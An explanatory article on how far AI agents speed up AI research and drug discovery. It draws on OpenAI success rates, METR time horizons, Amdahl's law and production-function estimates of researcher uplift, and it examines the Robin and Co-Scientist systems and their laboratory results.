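# How AI agents change the speed of research and deployment, and what still slows it

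## The steps of a research cycle and what AI agents do in them

A research cycle turns a question into a result that somebody uses. People choose a question, read what others have found, design a study, build what it needs, run it, analyse the outcome, report it, get it approved and put it to use. AI agents now do part of the work in most of these steps. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a computing cluster. The model receives the goal and a record of everything done so far, then writes a command. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model returns a result, the budget runs out or a person steps in.

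### One project, from question to use

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, three researchers at an AI company suspect that their training data, the text a language model learns from, contains too many near-copies of the same documents. They think removing the copies would produce a better model with the same amount of computation.

They had a dozen other ideas and chose this one. An agent can help with the choice: it takes in the team's earlier results and returns a list of candidate questions with a rough cost for each. People still decide which to pursue, and they also supply most of the important ideas, at least by their own account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the staff who worked on pre-training,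 the first long stage of training, credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working some ideas out in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one of them credited Codex with key insights. (These are the recollections of people who would otherwise get the credit, so some caution is in order.)

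The next step is reading. The agent takes the question, searches for papers on duplicate training data, opens the promising ones and returns a summary with references. The team decides which findings to trust. If the agent misses a paper that already settled the question, the team may later spend weeks rediscovering the answer.

In the design step, the agent drafts a plan from the question and the summary. It might propose two training runs with equal computing power, one on the original data and one on the cleaned data, along with a rule for what counts as a near-copy and a test for comparing the two models. The researchers decide what result would count as success, preferably before they see any results.

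The next step is implementation. The agent writes the code that finds near-copies, produces the cleaned dataset, fixes its own bugs and submits a change to the codebase for a person to accept or reject. Writing code for research and infrastructure is by far the largest use of agents at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Agents are more dependable at some other tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 43% of assignments to build research infrastructure without human intervention between August and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the rate at 25% for code in the systems that serve finished models to users.

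To run the study, the agent submits the two training jobs to the cluster, watches the error curves, restarts a job when a machine fails, and returns the logs and trained models. Whoever controls the computing budget decides whether the jobs may start. OpenAI puts agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. Monitoring by agents frees researchers from watching the runs and may catch a failure overnight instead of the next morning, but the speed of the chips still determines how long a run without failures takes.

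When the runs finish, the agent reads the logs, compares the models, checks whether they differ by more than chance variation between runs, and returns charts with a draft finding. The team decides whether to believe the finding, and the agent then drafts a memo, which the researchers correct and sign. TechRadar gives success rates of 58% for analysis and 69% for communication. All these percentages describe assignments that researchers chose to hand over, so the 58% rate does not mean that agents can do 58% of all analysis.

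The memo now goes to the person responsible for the company's next model. An agent can collect the evidence and answer routine queries, but a manager, and perhaps a security or legal team, must find time to read the memo. If they approve, an agent can add the cleaned data to the training pipeline and later watch the new model for faults as the first users try it. People decide whether to release or withdraw the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same division of work at OpenAI, where people set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system.

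Real projects are less orderly. *2026 Journeys* (2026), from the University of Michigan's data and AI institute, MIDAS, divides research into its own nine phases and describes how researchers skip ahead, circle back and discover in phase seven that they made a bad choice in phase one. In the data-cleaning project, the team might get a puzzling result and have to go back, redefine "near-copy" and repeat both runs. Each return to an earlier step adds calendar time, however quickly the agent rewrites the code.

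Researchers can choose how much to delegate to agents. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) compares several divisions of labour. In "vibe researching", people supply the ideas, check quality and are accountable for the result. Agents review the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the text under human guidance, and people and agents share the design of experiments. At the most automated end of the scale, AI does everything, either AI or nobody checks quality, and accountability is "unclear". The article proposes a way to think about the practice and does not measure how many researchers work in each way.

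### Epoch AI's six phases

Measuring automation requires a fixed list of steps, and the research institute Epoch AI published one for AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Its six phases are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, which economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too coarse for this purpose because it includes tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software.

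Each of Epoch AI's phases has inputs and outputs. The "Run" phase, for example, might take in a benchmark with its supporting software and produce a set of final results. It consists of monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the service to users reliable, each of which is divided into individual tasks. The full list has more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI's staff split a task when they thought AI would automate two parts of it at very different times. They then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI assists while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, AI needs little or no human involvement.

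Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and acknowledges that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like a human workflow. For example, an agent may not need to write a memo for other agents. The list also has no phase for approval, and it includes deployment under "run". This makes sense for tracking researchers' daily work, but it leaves out the weeks a finished result spends waiting in someone's queue. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' work into these six phases.

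### Cycle time, throughput and speedup

Cycle time is the calendar time from the start of a piece of work to a result in use. Throughput is the number of pieces of work finished per unit of time. Speedup is the old time divided by the new time for the same work, measured for either a single step or the whole cycle.

Suppose the data-cleaning project takes twelve weeks and the team does one at a time. With agents, the team can run three side by side, but each still takes twelve weeks because it has to wait for its own training runs and approval. Throughput triples, but cycle time stays the same, so the speedup is 12/12 = 1.

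Now suppose that the team goes back to one project at a time and uses agents to cut the coding from three weeks to three working days. The speedup of that step is 15/3 = 5. The whole project shrinks from 12 weeks to 9.6, which is a cycle speedup of 1.25. (Amdahl's law, the rule that the unchanged part of a process caps the gain from speeding up the rest, covers the general case.)

Extra throughput can be as good as speed when projects don't depend on each other. A company can pursue three unrelated questions at once, and may care little which answer arrives first. But if the second project needs the answer to the first, running them in parallel gains nothing. Much of the news about agents concerns parallel work. According to Infobae, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. That is a sign of higher throughput and possibly of shorter cycles too, but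 the figure alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

### From suggesting code to hours of work

The first widely used coding assistants, from 2021 on, suggested the next few lines of code for the programmer to accept or reject. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for describing a program in plain language and accepting whatever the model writes. He later released AutoResearch, which, as Feng and Liu describe it, lets agents change training code, run experiments and build on the results overnight. Staff at OpenAI also moved from chatbots to agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use of Codex was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025.

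The usual yardstick for this change is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper (2025), defines the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. To get it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

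P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a success rate of one half. METR's paper found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent versions of the chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and in November METR released an update with much longer tasks.

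These hours measure how hard a task is for people. METR says they are not how long an agent can work alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that software can check, and the human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an insider would. Some doublings are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

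Figures from daily work are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The gap is wider when the user needs reliable results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success. From company data he calculates about 16 minutes for agents at OpenAI, after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough, because the companies and METR estimate human time differently and researchers may give agents harder work as they improve. Still, the internal figures are the better guide to real projects, where agents can often do an afternoon's work alone but somebody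 needs to check whether they succeeded.

### What counts as evidence

Claims about acceleration rest on different kinds of evidence. The cleanest is the randomised trial, in which experimenters assign AI to people or tasks at random and compare how long the work takes. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, a difference too large to be chance must come from the AI. The result holds for the people, tasks and version of the tool tested, and that version may be out of date by the time of publication. Hardly anyone can randomise a project that lasts a year, so trials mostly measure how much AI speeds up a single step.

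Telemetry, the records that tools keep automatically, covers everyone all year and does not depend on memory. It counts activity, such as lines of code, experiments started and hours of agent work. OpenAI cautioned that such counts are easier to collect than to interpret, The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but Help Net Security notes that the company linked the rise partly to computing power, which had become more plentiful over the same period.

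People can report things that logs don't record, such as which suggestion rescued a failing idea, but they are poor at estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. In informal polls in October 2026, staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had spent weeks examining the company's internal data, measured progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual is not the same as a faster company. Because of that second reason, the two figures would differ somewhat even if everyone had answered perfectly.

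METR's time horizon comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. Benchmarks allow a fair comparison between models but favour work that is easy to score. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

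The most direct evidence of faster progress is the record of final outcomes, such as findings that others confirm, software that people keep using, and drugs that reach patients. This evidence also arrives last, and it rarely shows what caused the progress. METR's figure for Anthropic is an early attempt at this kind of evidence. It tracks how quickly the company's finished models improve, though it uses benchmark scores to do so. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and stresses how uncertain that share is. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

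## How much the whole cycle gains when some steps speed up

Most trials time a single step, so anyone who wants to know the effect on a whole project has to calculate it. The usual starting point is Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole program. The same arithmetic applies when agents speed up only some steps of a project.

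### Amdahl's law

Let p be the share of the original time that goes into the steps that get faster, and s the speedup of those steps. The speedup of the whole project is then

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 days of reading and coding and 50 days of training runs, discussion and approval. If agents make the reading and coding 10 times faster, those steps take 5 days and the whole project takes 55, a speedup of 100 / 55, or about 1.8. Even if agents read and coded instantly, the other 50 days would remain, so speeding up those two steps can't make the project more than twice as fast.

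The first increases in agents' speed bring most of the gain. If agents do half of a 100-day project 10 times faster, the project takes 55 days. Doubling their speed again, to 20 times, saves only 2.5 more days, while cutting the other steps by a tenth saves 5. Averaging the speedups of the two halves gives 5.5, three times the true figure of about 1.8. The correct total comes from dividing each step's old time by its own speedup and adding the results. Some steps may even slow down. If reviewers need 10 days instead of 5 because nobody on the team wrote the code they are reading, the total rises from 55 days to 60.

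The cap matters most for forecasts of enormous speedups. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario, AI research runs 25 times faster once a "superhuman AI researcher" exists and 250 times faster later. A 250-fold speedup is possible only if the steps that keep their old pace take up at most 0.4% of the original time, less than half a day of the 100-day project. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* therefore argues that the forecast needs almost every detail of the work to speed up. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepted that this objection rested mostly on a misreading, because the forecasters had meant a system that can do everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do. That leaves a disagreement about how long such a system would take to build.

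### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. The AI 2027 forecasters argued that AI could also remove work by choosing better experiments. Suppose four experiments of 10 days each take up 40 of the 50 slower days. An agent that could tell in advance that two of them weren't worth running would cut the project from 55 days to 35, for a total speedup of 2.9, well past the supposed limit of 2. The essay replies that good judgment about experiments is an advanced skill that will probably arrive late, and that it cannot make up for every slow step. Both points seem right, but they only affect when projects could exceed the limit and by how much.

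People can also work on other projects while they wait, which raises throughput. If a researcher is busy for only 10 of the 50 days that the slower steps take, her own work on the project falls from 60 days to 15. She can then finish four times as many projects in a year, provided the cluster has room for the extra experiments and her managers can handle four times as many requests.

Finally, people shift their time towards tasks that AI has made faster. METR (2026) separates three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before AI. Uplift on new tasks compares how long their current work takes with how long it would take without AI. Uplift in value is the increase in what their output is worth.

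METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and used to write four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a code change takes. The engineer still splits the day equally between the two tasks, and now writes four documents and eight code changes. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take twelve hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of code changes, the gain is 41%.

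The 33% again follows from Amdahl's law, with p = 0.5 and s = 2. The law therefore gives a floor for the gain in value for people who divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. The range widens as the speedup grows. When AI cuts a code change from five hours to one, METR's figures are 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks.

People tend to notice the time AI saves on new tasks, which can greatly overstate its benefit. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of the two started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one at the first attempt. Months of work had become minutes, but he had never thought the apps were worth months of work, so the gain in value was modest. The same caution applies to METR's (2026) estimates of time savings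 from 5,305 coding-agent transcripts of seven of its staff. A language model judged how long each task would have taken without AI, and the time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The staff had chosen to give these tasks to an agent, so the gain in value was probably smaller than the time savings.

### Three production functions

The value people gain by shifting their time depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Here the inputs are code and everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas, experiment plans and written findings.

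With fixed proportions, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. In a Cobb-Douglas function, more code always helps, but each doubling takes twice as much new code as the last and gives the same proportional gain. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers both cases and others. It has one extra number, the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, at σ = 1 the function is Cobb-Douglas, and at very high values the inputs are nearly interchangeable.

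Let C be the amount of code and N the amount of other work, both as multiples of their level before AI, and let β be the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Output Y is then

Fixed proportions: Y = min(C, N)

Cobb-Douglas: Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Constant elasticity: Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Now suppose AI makes coding g times faster per hour and researchers divide their time as well as possible. The constant-elasticity function gives a researcher uplift of

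U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this becomes 1 / ((1−β) + β/g), which is Amdahl's law. The law is the special case in which no kind of work can replace any other. For a researcher who spent half her time coding and now codes 10 times faster, the uplift is 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.3 at σ = 0.5, 3.2 at σ = 1 and 5.5 at σ = 2. Infinitely fast coding would give her an uplift of at most 2 at σ = 0 and 4 at σ = 0.5, but there is no limit when σ is 1 or more.

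A step can therefore hold up a project only to the extent that other inputs can't replace it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of agents that lack taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. If agents can help with only part of the research process, each additional agent contributes less than the last when the number of people stays the same.

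### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR used these functions to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken up half of researchers' time, that AI didn't help with the other half, and that a line of code was worth as much as before. The Cobb-Douglas function then gives

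U = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The 50% coding share is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The result depends heavily on this share, since the same formula gives 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%.

The elasticity of substitution, by contrast, hardly matters, because Kwa starts from the amount of code researchers actually produced, which depends on both how fast they code and how much time they choose to spend on it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast agents should spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require an enormous coding speedup, which would free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they should spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the same output.

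| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time on coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the row for 0.5, for example, time for other work rises from 50% to 83% of the day, so N becomes 1.66 while C is 8. The constant-elasticity formula then gives 2.75.

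This stability is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

where M is the multiple of code output. The term in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8 happens to be very close. If code output reached 30 times its old level, the term would be about 2.4, and moving σ by 0.5 would shift the estimate by roughly 30%.

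If research required code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, an eightfold increase in code would be impossible. Researchers who moved all their time to other work could at most double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. Kwa concludes that code and other work are not such strong complements, and he thinks σ is at least 0.5. But someone who believes that judgment is a hard bottleneck could take the same figure as a sign that researchers are producing code they don't need. Kwa's method cannot rule this out because it assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, and he concedes that coding may simply be more fun with an agent.

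The estimate would also be too high if AI uses more lines for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code per person at Anthropic by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4, or an uplift of 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, since code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

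Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. To account for this, he splits the work into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assumes that AI speeds up the low-stakes part much more. Uplift then falls to 2.33–2.66, or to 1.84–2.08 if the code is also 1.83 times as wordy.

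Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Kwa quotes one of them, Nate Rush, who finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding, and a speedup of just 1.3 there would raise the uplift from 2.83 to 3.2. Under Kwa's assumptions, uplift from coding alone exceeds 2 if useful code has grown more than fourfold, which means that at least half the lines must be worth as much as the old ones. A line count can't show whether they are, but Anthropic could check by sampling its code.

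### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers who get 2.83 times as much done don't make research 2.83 times faster, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a Cobb-Douglas formula for AI research, which Kwa adopts:

Overall research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (multiple of computing power)^0.45

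Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. (This differs from the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 in any Cobb-Douglas function.) If computing power does not change, the second factor is 1, so an uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. This may explain why Kwa's uplift is above 2 even though Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

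In this formula, an uplift of 3.5 is as valuable as having every employee think, write and hold meetings at 3.5 times normal speed. Redwood Research notes that having 3.5 times as many employees would be much less valuable.

The exponents are informed guesses. Redwood Research considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, an uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speedup of between 1.4 and 2.1, and doubling the overall speed requires an uplift of between 2.7 and 10. The Cobb-Douglas form is also an assumption. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that figure also held for researchers and computing power, an uplift of 2.83 would still give an overall speedup of about 1.7, but even infinitely fast researchers could not raise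 it above 6.4. The choice of function therefore has little effect on estimates for today but a very large effect on forecasts.

Computing power rarely stays fixed, either. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by the same formula speeds up research 1.6 times without AI. Anyone measuring faster progress has to remove this effect before crediting agents. Models also improve partly because training runs get larger, and speeding up researchers doesn't enlarge the runs. Redwood Research attributes about a third of AI progress to larger runs, and on that basis estimates that doubling the rate at which models improve would take an uplift of 5.3.

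### Queues at the unchanged steps

So far the slower steps have kept their old length. They can also get longer, because faster agents send more work to the same people. Suppose one reviewer can clear 10 code changes a day on average. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the simplest queueing model gives the average time from submission to approval as

T = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

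With 5 arrivals a day, a change takes 0.2 days. With 9, it takes a full day, so 80% more submissions make each change take five times as long. At 10 a day, arrivals match the reviewer's capacity, but the queue never settles because random gaps leave the reviewer idle at some times and overloaded at others, with no spare capacity to catch up. At 12 a day, the backlog grows by about two changes every day.

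This can cancel much of the gain that Amdahl's law predicts. If the 100-day project needs ten approvals in sequence, they take 2 days in total when the reviewer receives 5 changes a day and 10 days when the reviewer receives 9. At the higher rate, the project that agents had cut to 55 days takes 63, and its speedup falls from 1.8 to 1.6. Doubling the reviewer's capacity would cut the wait for each approval to about 0.1 days, even with 10 changes arriving a day, so adding a little capacity at the right step can save more time than a much faster coding agent.

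Coordination work within a team can grow in a similar way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a team whose members must fit their work together, which gets harder as each person's agents produce more. In one example, agents cut the human work in a task to a tenth of what it was. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, but the shortest completion time only falls from 100 units to 55. Liang chose the example's parameters for illustration, so it is useful for the direction of the effect, not its size.

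### The novelty bottleneck

Liang's main argument is that human judgment sets a limit much like Amdahl's. The model treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them is novel, in the sense that the agent cannot predict what the person wants, and the person has to supply the answer. People must also check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the work into pieces. Their total effort is

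H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision for checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents reduce the terms in the brackets, but a task twice as large still needs twice as much human effort. Liang is open about the fact that this follows almost directly from the assumptions.

The share ν corresponds to 1 − p in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of scientific work consists of new insights and agents do the rest instantly, science can speed up by at most a factor of 10. According to Liang, more agents can't shorten that tenth, because each insight depends on understanding the results of the one before. A thousand agents can test a thousand variants of an idea at once, but they can't yet start on the question that the winning variant will raise.

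Liang's own simulation suggests that correcting an agent's mistakes can take more human effort than making novel decisions. When 10% of decisions are novel, human effort averages 0.38 units per decision, compared with 1 without an agent. Correcting mistakes accounts for about 0.23 of this, novel decisions for 0.10 and checking for 0.05. In that case, more reliable agents would reduce human effort a great deal before novelty limited further gains.

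The argument's weakest assumption is that the novel share is fixed. Halving it from 10% to 5% would double the maximum gain from 10 to 20. Liang concedes that the share shrinks as agents learn from more examples and once-novel tasks become routine, and says that learning during a task is the most likely way for the paper's model to fail. The studies behind the paper mostly cover tools from 2025. OpenAI estimates that, since then, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete alone has doubled in seven months. Agents fail for many reasons besides novelty, so this doesn't measure the novel share, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the share is fixed.

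The novel share of each project might stay about the same anyway, because researchers look for unanswered questions and move on when one kind of problem becomes routine. Even if the novel share of last year's projects fell steeply, the share in this year's might barely change. Each project would then still have to wait for human insight, but the projects would be more ambitious, and Amdahl's law would understate the benefit for the same reason it does when an engineer changes her mix of tasks.

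Work that must happen in sequence can still be sped up. Liang grants that an AI system that thought 100 times faster than a person could compress a year of successive insights into a few days. The limit on adding more agents would remain, but human thinking speed would no longer set the pace. The cap of 1/ν therefore holds only if people keep supplying the insights. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns is the share of technical advances that AI produces, and they ask AI companies to publish that figure.

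## Reading papers, proposing hypotheses and analysing data

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose medical treatments: Robin, from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, and Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind and its partners. In both systems, several agents search the literature and rank ideas, and people then test some of those ideas on living cells. Readers of the papers can follow the agents' ideas from the first search to a laboratory result and see which steps take the most time.

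### From papers to a ranked list

Robin chains many literature searches together, as Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues explain in *Robin* (2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper. The user enters the name of a disease. Robin generates general questions about it and sends them to Crow, an agent that writes short literature summaries. From these, Robin lists ten possible causes of the disease, and Crow writes a report on a laboratory test for each. Another language model compares the reports in pairs, and the top-ranked report determines the experiment. After a second round of reading, Robin lists 30 drugs to try. Falcon, an agent that writes longer reviews, sets out the case for and against each drug, and a second set of pairwise comparisons ranks them.

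The ranking assumes that each proposal i has a strength a_i and beats proposal j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(a_j − a_i))

Two equally strong proposals each win half the time, and a proposal whose strength is 1 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time. Software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. Ten reports make only 45 pairs, so Robin compares them all, but for thirty drugs it compares a random 300 of the 435 pairs. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and rest on the same idea.

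The tournament's ranking depends on how well the model compares proposals. Specialists also compared some of Robin's drug proposals, and on average 7.25 of the model's top ten were in the specialists' top ten. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the team had used specialists' comparisons to write the model's instructions. When the same pair came up again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time and the specialists 61%, though consistent choices can still be wrong.

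After people run the experiment and upload the data, an agent called Finch writes and runs code to analyse it. Finch's choices vary from run to run, so Robin can launch ten separate analyses and look for results that most of them share. Those results then shape the next list of drugs.

### Robin's drug for an eye disease

FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin used 151 papers to list possible causes and about 400 more to list drugs. The top-ranked plan was to help the cells behind the retina swallow and clear debris, a process called phagocytosis.

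The researchers tested the five highest-ranked candidates. They grew retinal cells in dishes, added each drug and then added tiny beads that glow once a cell swallows them. Robin's plan called for fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were available. Y-27632 made the cells swallow more beads. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound switched on, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. In the second round, the team tested ten more drugs. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, worked best.

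The agent, Finch, calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist's analysis gave 1.75-fold. The scientist also subtracted background glow, but there was too little of it to be a likely explanation for the fourfold gap. The *Nature* version gives 1.89-fold, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Both analyses found an increase, but Finch's first figure made the drug look far stronger.

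The idea also had a clear source, as one paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells to swallow more. In a commentary that Clinical Laboratory International summarises, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine points out that the successful hypotheses from both systems largely recombine published facts. Such recombination could still help patients if it shortened delays like the 22 years that Ghareeb and colleagues count between the key insight about ketamine and its new use. But ripasudil has so far passed tests only in cells, and Nature Asia notes that Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

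### The hours behind Robin's speedup

The *Nature* paper on Robin, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, puts the "total cognitive labour" of a discovery cycle at an estimated 872–937 hours for people and less than two hours with Robin. That is a more than 400-fold saving in time (872 / 2 = 436). Some accounts give a 200-fold saving, but that would leave more than four hours of work.

Cognitive labour means reading, proposing and analysing. It excludes the laboratory work, which was slow in Robin's case because the cells had to cover the bottom of the dish and then sit for another seven days before each test. People also prepared the raw gene data for Finch and wrote the detailed instructions it needed to produce reliable results. The 872–937 hours are an estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same problem.

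*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project took two and a half months from the first idea for Robin to the submission of the paper. That includes building the system, so a second project should take less time, but still weeks.

Laboratory work limits how much an agent can speed up the whole cycle, as a rough calculation shows. At 40 hours a week, 900 hours of reading and analysis would take one person 22.5 weeks. If growing the cells and running the test takes two weeks, using the agent shortens the cycle from 24.5 weeks to about 2.05, a speedup of about 12. A team that had shared the reading would gain less, because its original cycle would have been shorter.

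The times reported for other systems have similar exclusions. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, agents designed, ran and wrote up a psychology experiment with 288 participants in about 17 hours, excluding the time spent collecting data.

### Co-Scientist's laboratory tests

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that starts from a research goal a scientist writes in plain language. Co-Scientist uses separate agents to generate hypotheses, check them against the literature, rank them in a tournament of simulated debates and rewrite them. Another agent reviews the whole tournament, and its output feeds into the next round. Scientists can add their own ideas or change direction at any point.

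Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system used more computing time. But those ratings come from a language model's comparisons, and Gottweis and colleagues stress that they are not an independent measure of quality. They also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 problems. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the four systems' average of 2.5.

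The laboratory results are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the team had Co-Scientist search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, three of which worked against leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients, so success in a dish is weak evidence that a drug will help patients.

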